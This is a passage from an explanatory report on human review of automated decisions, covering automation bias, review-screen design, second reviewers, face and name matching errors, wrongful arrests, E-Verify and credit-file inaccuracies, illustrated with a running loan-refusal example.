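In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on judging the tone of reviews and answering law school admission test questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (2024), by Julia Cecil and colleagues, reports five experiments on personnel selection with 1,403 students and human resources employees. Wrong advice made the participants' decisions worse, and explaining it with heat maps or charts did little to prevent this.

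In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations did reduce overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow, because checking the AI's route then took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were hard to follow worked less well. People also relied less on wrong advice when they earned more for a correct answer.

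This suggests judging an explanation by whether it makes an error quicker to find than redoing the task would. "Short residence" fails this test for Anna Berg because the officer can confirm that she moved two years ago, but not that the move makes her a worse risk. "Recent default: telephone bill, €180" is better because he can look it up.

The link helps only if it leads to a source that could contradict the reason on the screen. If the officer clicks on "recent default" and sees only the credit file, he finds the same mistaken entry that produced the reason. He also needs to see the applicant's bank statement, which shows the payment. Linking each reason to such a source takes the bank more work than displaying the reasons the model produces.

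### The FDA's test for clinical software

Under US federal law, software that makes recommendations to health professionals is exempt from medical device regulation if it meets four criteria. One is that the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when they diagnose or treat a patient.

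The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA regulates software that doesn't meet the criteria as a medical device, rather than banning it.

To pass, developers should state the software's intended use, the patients it is for and the data it needs. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA also recommends a plain-language description of how they developed and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it. A doctor who must act within seconds can't review the basis of a recommendation, even if the screen presents it clearly.

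The test gives developers a commercial reason to make their recommendations checkable, but it covers only what the software is intended to allow. A hospital could buy software that passes and still give its doctors two minutes per patient. A description of the validation shows only how well the software works in general. To check whether it is wrong about a particular patient, a doctor needs that patient's data and the reasoning that connects the data to the recommendation.

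The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the mammography systems are devices in any case. Two newer products in the FDA's Breakthrough Devices programme use generative AI to draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check. In 2026 the agency asked for comments on how to evaluate such products, but according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, it has not proposed new requirements.

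### Making the reviewer think before approving

A system can also block approval until the reviewer has done something that requires thought. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three designs for the review step in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 online participants to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than they helped others, and a bank may be more worried about its other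 reviewers.

An "Are you sure?" box is much cheaper to build, but reviewers soon learn to click through it. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of drug safety warnings in hospital prescribing systems and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of these overrides were justified because the warnings were often irrelevant, but doctors who see many irrelevant warnings also learn to ignore the important ones.

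A better prompt requires the reviewer to enter something he can find only in the evidence. Before the officer can confirm Anna Berg's refusal, for example, the bank could require him to enter the date of her last payment to the telephone company. He would then have to open her bank statement, where he would see that she paid the bill in March. Asking him to explain his decision is a weaker check, since he can type "low score" forty times. The prompt would be a nuisance if it appeared in every case, so the bank could reserve it for refusals that depend on a single fact.

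### Workload, breaks and practice

Well-designed review screens won't help reviewers who lose out by using them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. A loan officer expected to handle twenty cases an hour has three minutes for each, including time to question the score, write down his reasons and ask a colleague.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases. That might keep reviewers motivated, but it also leads them away from errors the AI made confidently, so an employer would still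 have to assign some ordinary-looking cases for review at random.

The evidence for regular breaks is mixed. In laboratory experiments, people who watch for rare signals usually get worse at spotting them over time. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues looked for this pattern among 360 professionals who had read the mammograms of more than a million women, in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024). As the readers worked through a batch, they became faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no significant change in the share of cancers they found. These were experts reading ordinary batches, so the result is weak evidence about a clerk who approves refusals all day. Still, it suggests that an employer should measure when its own reviewers get worse before scheduling breaks.

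Long-term loss of skill may be a bigger problem. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before they began to use AI routinely, and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times and had no control group, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

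Practising without AI might prevent such a loss, but doctors who do so with real patients will probably miss some adenomas. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, AI support raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Reviewers whose work can be stored, such as radiologists, recruiters and loan officers, can instead practise on old cases with known answers, which takes only their time.

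### What a second reviewer adds

If two loan officers each miss 40% of wrong recommendations and work independently, together they will miss 16%. The same calculation applies to two people checking a biometric match.

Now suppose the second officer can see the first one's answer and simply follows it half the time. Out of 100 errors, the first officer misses 40. The second copies the answer in 20 of those cases. He examines the other 20 properly and misses eight. Together they miss 28 errors, which in a formula is

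0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.28

A second officer who works separately reduces missed errors by 24 percentage points, while one who copies the first officer's answer half the time reduces them by only 12, at nearly the same cost in salaries. Requiring separate checks, as the EU's two-person rule for biometric matches does, secures the larger reduction only if the software hides the first answer until the second person has submitted theirs.

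Hiding the answer isn't enough if both officers see the same incomplete evidence. Suppose each officer misses 40% of errors, and half of those are impossible to find from the screen, such as when a credit file belongs to another Anna Berg but shows no address. Both officers will always miss these errors, which make up 20% of the total. Each officer independently misses a quarter of the remaining errors, so both miss another 5% of the total. Altogether, 25% of errors get past both officers, even though neither influenced the other. Showing one officer the address might then be cheaper than hiring a second.

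A second reviewer also creates disagreements, and the rule for settling them matters as much as the second opinion. The next table again assumes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. Each reviewer works independently, catches 60% of wrong recommendations and reverses 5% of correct ones.

| Arrangement | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong decisions | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
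| No review | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| One reviewer | 40 | 45 | 85 | 1,000 |
| Two reviewers, either can reverse | 16 | 88 | 104 | 2,000 |
| Two reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 35 | 7 | 42 | 2,134 |

Letting either of two officers reverse a recommendation catches the most errors, but they also reverse so many correct recommendations that the bank would have done slightly better without any review. Adding a third officer halves the number of wrong decisions compared with a single reviewer, because two people rarely make the same false override. This is roughly why screening programmes use a consensus meeting or an arbiter. Letting either reviewer override can still be right where a missed error is much worse than a false override. For example, a wrong face match could lead to an arrest, while rejecting a correct match only means more investigation.

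AI can also replace one of the two people. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. In a simulation with old mammograms, Google's software would have cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7% as a second reader. Replacing a person with AI works only if the software assesses the original images. A model that uses another model's score, or that learned from the same faulty records, is likely to repeat that model's errors.

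### A review step for hiring

*Keeping an Eye on AI* includes a hiring example in which applicants record their answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores how well each applicant fits the job. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite, but may ignore them. The known weakness is that poor sound leads to transcription errors, especially if the applicant's first language isn't English, and these errors can lower the score.

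In the framework, people oversee this system at three levels. The manager checks individual applicants, using a tool that warns of poor sound or an unreliable transcript. A technician watches for changes in different groups' scores, and compliance officers assess whether a reported problem is a fairness issue. The manager can set a score aside and judge the applicant independently, while the technician and the compliance officers can stop the scoring altogether.

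The example leaves open what the manager sees first and how to use a second opinion. With the design choices above, a complete review could work like this:

1. The software checks the sound before it scores anyone. If the sound is poor, the recording goes to the manager without a score.
2. The manager watches the recording and rates each answer against the requirements of the job.
3. The screen then shows the score and the transcript, with a link from each sentence to the matching moment in the recording.
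4. If the manager's rating and the score point to different decisions, the manager notes which answers account for the difference.
5. A colleague who has seen neither the rating nor the score watches the disputed recordings and settles the decision.
6. The technician regularly compares scores and overrides across groups of applicants, which would reveal a pattern that neither the manager nor the colleague could see in a single recording.

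With 300 applicants and ten-minute recordings, the manager would need 50 hours just to watch them all. The employer could halve this by having the manager watch only 150 recordings: those with poor sound, those near the cut-off and a random share of the rest. But software alone would then decide about the other 150 applicants, which has legal consequences in the EU and the UK.

The warning tool can fail too. Calculating an exact word error rate requires a correct transcript to compare against, which doesn't exist for a new applicant, so the tool can only estimate how reliable the software's transcript is. If the software turns "I managed fifteen people" into "I managed fifty people", the tool may give no warning because the sentence is still fluent. The manager will notice the error only by listening to the answer.

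The researchers found in this example that a problem could go unhandled when two people are designated as overseers. A manager who hears several garbled transcripts may assume that the problem already shows on the technician's dashboard, while the technician waits for a report from the manager. The employer should therefore write down how many bad transcripts the manager must report, to whom, and who then has to switch the scoring off.

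## Matching a person to a record in a reference database

A reviewer who carefully checks an output against a record will still make a mistake if the record belongs to someone else. Software usually picks the record, and it works in much the same way whether it matches a face, a credit file or a name on a sanctions list.

In a face search, the software turns the submitted photograph, called the probe, into a list of numbers called a template. It has already done this for every photograph in the reference database. It compares the probe's template with each stored template and gives each pair a similarity score. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, explains in a test of police software that the user can generally adjust the threshold, which is the score a record must reach to appear in the results, and the number of candidates the search returns. An examiner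 then compares the candidates with the probe and decides whether any of them shows the same person.

A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and a missed match occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it, perhaps because one is blurred or ten years old. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more missed ones. Better software or better photographs can reduce both errors, but a police force limited to its current software and a blurred photograph can reduce one only by increasing the other.

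Some searches use no threshold. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021), a US agency that tests face recognition software, calls this "investigation" mode, as opposed to "identification" mode. If the person isn't in the database, an investigation search still returns the most similar faces, and the examiner has to reject them all.

### How many candidates are the right person

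Suppose a database holds one million records, and the software makes one false match per million comparisons of different people. Each search compares the person with about a million other people, so it returns one false candidate on average. Suppose also that the person being searched for is in the database half the time, and that the software finds them in 95% of those cases. An average search returns 0.475 correct candidates and one false one, so only 32% of candidates are correct (0.475 of 1.475).

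In general, let p be the chance that the person is in the database, h the share of those people the software finds, N the number of records and m the false match rate per comparison. The share of returned candidates who are correct is

ph / (ph + Nm)

The next table keeps h at 95% and m at one in a million.

| Records in the database | Person is there 90% of the time | 50% of the time | 10% of the time |
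|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 83% | 49% |
| 1 million | 46% | 32% | 9% |
| 10 million | 8% | 5% | 1% |

When a police force adds driving licence photographs to its custody photographs, the database is more likely to include the suspect, but it also includes many more innocent people who might look like the suspect. In the table, increasing the database from 100,000 records to 10 million lowers the share of correct candidates, even if the chance that it includes the suspect rises from 10% to 90%.

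If false candidates occur at random, about 37% of searches in the million-record database return none. So when the suspect isn't in the database, the police still get at least one innocent person to consider in about 63% of searches.

A higher threshold would help. Suppose it cuts the false match rate to one in ten million but lowers the share of people found from 95% to 90%. Then 82% of candidates are correct, but the police miss twice as many of the suspects who are in the database.

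Measurements of live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, show that a larger watchlist produces more false matches. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested software for two British police forces. Computer Weekly reports that, at the recommended threshold, the software would falsely match one person in 60,000 if the watchlist held 1,000 images, and one in 6,000 if it held 10,000. Both rates equal one false match per 60 million comparisons.

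With a false match rate that low and a short list, most alerts can be correct even though very few passers-by are on the list. According to POST, the UK Parliament's research office, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the London police's live system in 2024–25 were correct.

Searches of the UK's Police National Database are a harder case, because it holds more than 19 million custody photographs. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a version of the search known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects. A system that returns fewer false candidates should produce fewer suspects, though it may also miss some real leads.

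A single threshold can produce very different false match rates for different groups. In tests at a lower threshold, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, searches wrongly returned a candidate for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, whose rate was about 250 times that of white subjects. An average for the whole population would badly understate the risk to Black women.

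### What the best software achieves

The best face recognition software makes far fewer errors than the invented example. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports NIST's July 2024 results for software from the Japanese company NEC. The software missed 0.15% of people who were in the database, at a setting where it returned a false candidate in one of every thousand searches for people who were not. If half the people searched for were in the database, more than 99% of the candidates would be correct.

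The software has improved since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced in August that it ranked first in most of NIST's latest tests, including one that searched 12 million identities. It also said it had cut identification errors by more than 40% in the visa and border test since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no absolute error rates.

These results are a poor guide to the accuracy of an ordinary police search. NIST's main tests use photographs such as mugshots and visa pictures, whereas a detective may have a still from a ceiling camera. The police may also run older software than the version a company submits for testing. In his slides, NIST researcher Grother shows broad and lasting gains in accuracy up to 2026 but lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

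### People comparing unfamiliar faces

People make errors in more than 10% of comparisons of unfamiliar faces, according to the research summarised in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. Most people recognise their friends easily and assume they are equally good with strangers.

Choosing from a list of candidates is harder. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* describes a test based on passport checks, in which software returns the eight photographs most similar to an applicant's. Specialist facial examiners were right 69.1% of the time. Passport staff who reviewed such lists as part of their job were right 48.1% of the time, about the same as students (47.6%). In a later study, *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, people with exceptional natural ability, known as super-recognisers, scored 76%.

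The passport staff had regular practice, but people learn little from practice if they never find out when they were wrong. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* notes that the software could reliably find a matching identity among more than a million people, so the staff's errors limited the accuracy of the whole process.

Better software does not necessarily make this job easier, because the false candidates that remain look more like the probe. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested this with 801 untrained volunteers and four commercial algorithms. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of good-quality photographs, one pair at a time. Nine pairs showed different people whom an algorithm would match at some threshold, and three showed the same person. The volunteers did not see any scores or the algorithm's decisions.

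Human reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that the software lets through only at a low threshold, but 21% of those it lets through at a much stricter one. The rate at the stricter threshold varied nearly twofold between algorithms that were about equally accurate. A buyer who compares only the software's error rates could therefore choose an algorithm whose mistakes are unusually hard for staff to spot.

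A strict threshold is still better at preventing false matches. Out of a million comparisons of different people, about 900 score in the low band that Edakoth and colleagues tested and about nine in the strict band. If reviewers accept 21% of the nine, about two false matches get through, compared with about 77 from the low band.

The volunteers also recognised only 67% of the true pairs. If the volunteers' error rates held for the million-record example, reviewers would see 475 correct candidates and 1,000 false ones in 1,000 searches. They would confirm about 318 of the correct candidates and 210 of the false ones. The share of correct candidates would rise from 32% to 60%, but the reviewers would have rejected a third of the correct candidates.

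This is only a rough estimate. Edakoth and colleagues chose the most difficult pairs in each band, trained examiners would probably do better, and volunteers who mostly saw pairs of different people may have leaned towards answering "different". But working conditions could also be worse than in the experiment, with poorer photographs and an algorithm's result on the screen. A close lookalike is also likely to fool both people in a two-person check.

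### How rank and score influence the examiner

An examiner who sees the software's result tends to shift their own judgement towards it. In experiments in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, people judged pairs of faces already labelled as the same person or different people. Their accuracy fell when the label was wrong.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* found that volunteers could tell true pairs from false ones equally well with and without such a label, but a "same person" label made them more willing to call any pair a match. They were looking at the faces, so telling them to look more carefully might not remove the effect. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found that the same kind of label had more influence when the faces were masked. People seem to rely more on the software when they can see less, which is also when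 the software is likely to do worse.

The best evidence on how a candidate's rank in the list affects examiners comes from fingerprints. Itiel Dror and colleagues (2012) put prepared candidate lists into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners and varied the position of the matching print. Examiners were more likely to make false identifications near the top of the list, even when the matching print was further down. The position of the matching print also affected whether they wrongly ruled it out. Software could show the candidates in random order and hide their scores, but examiners would lose useful information, because the top candidate is more likely to be right than the fiftieth.

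A shorter list can also help. Heyer and colleagues compared lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces in a study that included professional examiners in the Australian government. Longer lists led to more false matches and fewer correct ones, according to a summary in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026).

### Two wrongful arrests

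In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, a theft he hadn't committed. The Michigan State Police had searched 49 million photographs for a match to a still from the shop's camera. The software returned 243 candidates, nearly all of which had to be wrong, and the examiner chose the ninth, an old driving licence photograph of Williams.

The police then put Williams's photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video picked him out. The software, the examiner and the contractor had all compared his face with pictures from the same camera, so their agreement added little independent evidence. The log that the EU requires for remote biometric identification would have recorded the database and the examiner's name, but not necessarily that there were 242 other candidates.

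A line-up is weak confirmation of a database match, even with a real eyewitness, because the search has already chosen someone who looks like the culprit. Argueta and colleagues had 104 students memorise a man's face and then look for him in line-ups of six photographs. In some line-ups, the most similar face from a database replaced his. Students picked this innocent lookalike 8% of the time when the database held 500 images, 9% with 5,000 and 20% with 24,000.

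The experiment used only eight men's faces, and the team tested the largest database in a separate phase with some different faces, so the exact increase is uncertain. An increase is plausible, since NIST (2019) also observes that larger databases tend to produce higher scores because they contain more similar people. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 bars police from holding a line-up after a face recognition match unless other evidence supports the suspicion.

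Police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon for a crime in Jacksonville Beach after software gave his photograph a similarity score of 93%, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. He sued in June 2026, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The ACLU of Florida, which represents him, says that the suspect was a regular at a local restaurant, while Dillon lived five hours away and had told police that he had never been to the town. A search of licence-plate cameras had found no sign of his car near the restaurant. The police allegedly left all this evidence out of their application for the arrest warrant.

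A score of 93% is a point on the algorithm's own scale, not a 93% chance that the police have the right man, though a judge could easily read it that way. The chance that a candidate is correct also depends on the size of the database and on whether the culprit is in it, since the chance is zero at any score if he isn't.

### Matching by name alone

Comparing names can also produce a false match. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in California. His TransUnion credit report contained an alert that his name was a "potential match" to one on the US Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The dealer refused to sell him the car, and his wife bought it instead.

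In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the Supreme Court explains that TransUnion compared only first and last names. The software ignored dates of birth, Social Security numbers and even middle initials, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *Son of Spokeo Article III standing in class actions* (2021).

The calculation for faces also applies to names. Suppose that one in a million car buyers is on the list, and that one in 10,000 has the same first and last name as someone who is. Among a million buyers, the software flags one listed person and 100 namesakes, so about 1% of alerts are correct. Adults of working age have roughly 20,000 possible birth dates, so if the software also checks date of birth, the chance that any of the 100 namesakes still matches is about one in 200.

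Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to third parties could seek damages for the inaccurate alerts (Jones Day, *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions*, 2021). There was no proof that TransUnion had sent the other 6,332 people's alerts to anyone. The ruling limits who can sue over a bad match, but it does not make name-only matching acceptable.

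Later that year the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, advised that matching by name alone did not meet the accuracy standard of US credit-reporting law. It noted that the risk of a mismatch was greater for Hispanic, Asian and Black people, because surnames are less varied in these groups. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew this advice along with dozens of other guidance documents. The law's accuracy standard remains, but lenders and credit agencies have less official guidance on interpreting it.

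### E-Verify

A false match to a name on a sanctions list hurts an innocent person. In E-Verify, the US government's system for checking whether new hires may legally work, a missed match hurts workers because they need the system to find their records.

Only 14% of US employers used E-Verify as of June 2025, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Employment Verification*, although some states require it. The check works like this:

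1. The employer enters the new hire's details, and the system compares them with Social Security and Homeland Security records. For some documents, the employer also compares the photograph on the document with the one in the government's records.
2. If the details don't match, the system reports a mismatch, officially a "tentative nonconfirmation". The employer has ten federal working days to tell the worker privately.
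3. The worker can contest the result, and then has eight federal working days to contact the agency concerned. The employer may not dismiss the worker because of the mismatch while the case is open.
4. If the worker doesn't contest the mismatch or can't resolve it, the employer may dismiss them.

The procedure leaves much of the checking to the worker, who knows the facts best and has the strongest reason to correct an error. But it fails if the employer never tells the worker about the mismatch, or if the worker can't get to a government office in time.

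The Associated Press' *What is E-Verify, which is used to vet employment eligibility?* reports that employers ran about 43.5 million checks in the 2024 fiscal year and that E-Verify confirmed 98.3% of them automatically. Jenks, a witness before a House committee, testified that in the first half of the 2025 fiscal year E-Verify confirmed 97.8% of 21.3 million cases almost instantly and another 0.19% after a mismatch. The remaining 2.02% ended with a finding that the worker was not authorised.

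The 0.19% is about 40,000 people in six months who were allowed to work but first had to clear up a mismatch. This is the minimum number of wrong mismatches, because an authorised worker who gives up and leaves is counted as unauthorised. Very few of the workers in the 2.02% contested the result, and the figures can't show how many of the others would have won. A 2012 study by the research company Westat put the rate of wrong mismatches at 0.3% overall and 0.2% for US citizens, according to written testimony on the website of the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats.

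Contesting a mismatch doesn't always help. E-Verify's *Alert* describes a technical fault that affected cases referred to the Social Security Administration between 9 April and 5 May 2025. Some workers received a final refusal even after visiting an office to resolve the mismatch. E-Verify told employers to open new cases for these workers, but this did little for those whose employers missed the alert.

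E-Verify can also make false matches. If a worker uses another person's real name and Social Security number, the details match. In 2009 Westat estimated that the system wrongly confirmed about half of the unauthorised workers it checked. Comparing photographs can catch some of these workers, but only if the government has a picture for the document and the employer is good at comparing unfamiliar faces.

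### Which identifiers help, and whom they fail

An extra identifier reduces false matches if it usually agrees when two records belong to the same person and rarely agrees when they don't. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned this into a method in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). For each field, they compared how often it agrees in these two cases.

Clerks sometimes mistype dates of birth, so suppose the date agrees in 98% of true pairs and in one in 20,000 false pairs. Agreement then multiplies the odds of a true match by 19,600. Agreement on sex multiplies them by only about two. By the same reasoning, agreement on a rare surname raises the odds more than agreement on a common one. If the fields are independent, the software can multiply these figures into a total score and apply a threshold, as it does for faces.

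A name and date of birth are not enough to identify a person in a large database. In 2011 the public hospital system in Harris County, Texas, reported having 2,488 patients named Maria Garcia, of whom 231 shared a date of birth with another Maria Garcia. Chance alone would produce about 200 such patients even if birth dates were spread evenly over 80 years. A receptionist who confirms a patient's name and date of birth could therefore open another woman's chart, which lists that woman's allergies and medicines. The hospitals began scanning patients' palms to tell them apart.

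A unique number, such as a Social Security or patient number, is the best way to tell people apart, but only if they have one and nobody mistypes it. Matching by name can fail for people who marry, have two surnames or come from countries with a different alphabet. Forum Together's *Fact Sheet* lists misspellings and married names among the reasons E-Verify has wrongly flagged people who were allowed to work. Matching by address can fail for people who move often, and matching by date of birth can fail for refugees whose documents give only a year.

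Software that requires every field to agree makes these failures worse. If each of four fields is correct 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all four agree for only 92% of true pairs, so the software misses about one person in thirteen. Combining the evidence from all the fields into a score is fairer, because a wrong address needn't outweigh a correct name, birth date and number. Cases with middling scores can then go to a human reviewer, who should see the fields that disagree as well as those that match.

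Anna Berg's new address could make a correct match less likely if the credit agency still has the address from before her move. Her old town wouldn't distinguish her from the other Anna Berg, who still lives there. The bank could ask for her full previous address and date of birth on the application form. These would probably separate the two files, although the right one would still contain the unpaid telephone bill.

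## Errors in reference records and how they are corrected

Even if the software finds the right person's record, the record may be wrong. If Anna Berg's loan officer checks the refusal only against her credit file, he confirms the mistaken entry about her telephone bill, and his name in the bank's log makes that entry look more reliable.

A record can fail in several ways, and different evidence reveals each of them.

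| Fault | Example in Anna Berg's file | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False entry | A loan she never took out | The lender has no contract with her |
| Stale entry | The telephone bill she paid in March still appears as unpaid | Her bank statement |
| Missing entry | Ten years of mortgage payments do not appear | Her own documents, since nothing in the file points to the gap |
| Merged data | The other Anna Berg's debts appear alongside hers | An address or birth date that isn't hers |
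| Change after the decision | The bank refuses her in May, and the agency corrects the bill in June | A copy of the file from May |

A default may be correctly removed from a credit file after a loan officer has refused the applicant because of it. Anyone who opens the file later will see no default and may think the officer refused her for no reason.

ProPublica (2026) describes a Colorado accountant whose credit score fell by about 85 points because of her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. Lenders told a man in Arkansas that he didn't have enough years of credit because his mortgage had disappeared from his file by mistake. A loan officer might question a strange debt but would be unlikely to notice a missing mortgage.

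### How often credit files are wrong

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, ran the most thorough study of credit files and published the main results in 2012. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) explains the method. With a researcher's help, 1,001 people chosen to represent Americans with credit files reviewed their reports from the three national credit agencies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. If they found an error that could affect their credit score, they disputed it through the normal legal procedure. The FTC counted the error as confirmed if the credit agency then changed the report.

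Of the participants, 26% found at least one such error and 21% had a report changed. The changes altered the credit scores of 13% of participants and moved 5% into a better risk category, which could have meant a cheaper loan.

This method let the agencies decide whether their own records were wrong. The FTC's researchers interviewed 121 people a year after their disputes had failed at least in part. Of these, 31% now accepted that the agency had been right, but nearly 70% still believed their report contained an error. The method could also overcount errors, because an agency must delete an entry it can't verify, even if the entry is true.

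An earlier study by the research group PERC found fewer serious errors. The Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), the credit agencies' trade body, paid for the study. PERC (2017) reports that errors had lowered the risk category in 0.5% of cases, compared with 2.2% in the FTC study. It says its own figure would be a little over 1% if its participants had disputed entries as often as the FTC's. PERC calls the 2.2% a share of participants, but *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports*, a sheet on the Utah legislature's website, gives it as a share of reports. Each participant had three reports, so the FTC's figure per person is higher, at 5%.

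A bank that buys one report per applicant could therefore expect an error of this size in about 22 of every 1,000 files. An officer who checked each output only against the file would catch none of these errors, even if every comparison were perfect.

The newest survey found much higher error rates, but its evidence is weaker. In Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024), 44% of the people who could check their reports said they had found an error. 34% reported errors in personal information, such as a name or address, and 27% reported errors about debts. More than 4,000 volunteers took part in February 2024, and Consumer Reports' *Almost Half of Participants in Credit Checkup Study Find Errors* (2024) acknowledges that they were not nationally representative. Nobody verified the errors, and a misspelt old address may not affect a score, so the survey can't show that files have become worse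 since the FTC study. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) still relied on the FTC's figures in June 2026.

Complaints are an even poorer measure. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) received about 5.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2025, out of 6.6 million in total, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) notes that one person can complain about up to four companies in one session, and that credit repair firms also use the system. The National Consumer Law Center's claim that 5 million people complained about the three big agencies in 2025 is therefore probably too high.

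### Criminal records and medication lists

Employment background checks did far worse in a small study by the sociologists Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart, which Accurso describes in *Systemic Failures in Background Check Reporting Is Ruining Lives*. The study covered 101 people in New Jersey who had faced at least one criminal charge. Lageson and Stewart compared each person's official state record with a report from a regulated background-check company and one from an unregulated "people search" website. They treated the state record as the truth because the state identifies people by fingerprints or similar evidence, and they checked it by interviewing the participants.

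The state records contained 1,323 charges. The regulated reports left out 672 of these, or 51%, and included 472 charges that were not in the state records, which works out to about 42% of all charges in the regulated reports. On the people-search websites, 73.5% of charges had no match in the state records. More than half of the participants had at least one charge wrongly added, and about 90% had at least one missing, according to the University of Maryland's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out*.

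One man's state record listed two drug charges, but his regulated report added 78 more, with convictions for armed robbery, burglary and arson. Another participant lost a job because the check returned the conviction of a man with the same name and birthday and a nearly identical Social Security number. Some reports also left out how a case had ended, so an employer could think a dismissed charge was still pending.

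These rates don't apply to ordinary job applicants. Legal aid organisations had referred the participants, all of whom had a record, so the study couldn't measure how often someone with no record is given another person's record. These companies may also have lawfully left out some of the missing charges, because US law generally bars them from reporting old charges that didn't lead to a conviction. And a New Jersey record could omit a real charge from another state, so that the charge would count as false.

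In health care, a pharmacist or doctor often checks a prescription against the patient's medication list. In *Discrepancies in the Use of Medications* (2000), Susanna Bedell and colleagues compared the records of 312 American outpatients with the patients' medicine bottles and their own accounts of what they took. The records didn't match for 76% of patients. Of the 545 discrepancies, 51% were medicines that the patient took but the record lacked, 29% were medicines in the record that the patient didn't take, and 20% were differences in dose.

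The study is old, and some discrepancies were not clerical errors, since a patient may have stopped taking a pill. But the cause of a discrepancy makes little difference to software that warns of dangerous drug combinations. If a blood thinner is missing from the list, the software gives no warning about it, and a pharmacist who checks the result against the same list will also find no problem. Asking the patient to bring in the bottles would work better than checking the list again.

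### The path of a credit-file dispute

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people the right to dispute an entry and requires the credit agency to "reinvestigate" it. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax, which was handling about 765,000 disputes a month, shows how this works for most debts:

1. The person disputes the entry online, by post or by telephone, and can attach documents such as a letter from the lender.
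2. The agency turns the complaint into one or two numeric codes, sometimes with a short line of text. It must notify the lender or other company that reported the debt, known as the furnisher, within five business days.
3. The codes and documents go to the furnisher on a standard electronic form through e-OSCAR, a system that the credit agencies own jointly.
4. The furnisher investigates and replies with a two-digit code, which tells the agency to keep, change or delete the entry.
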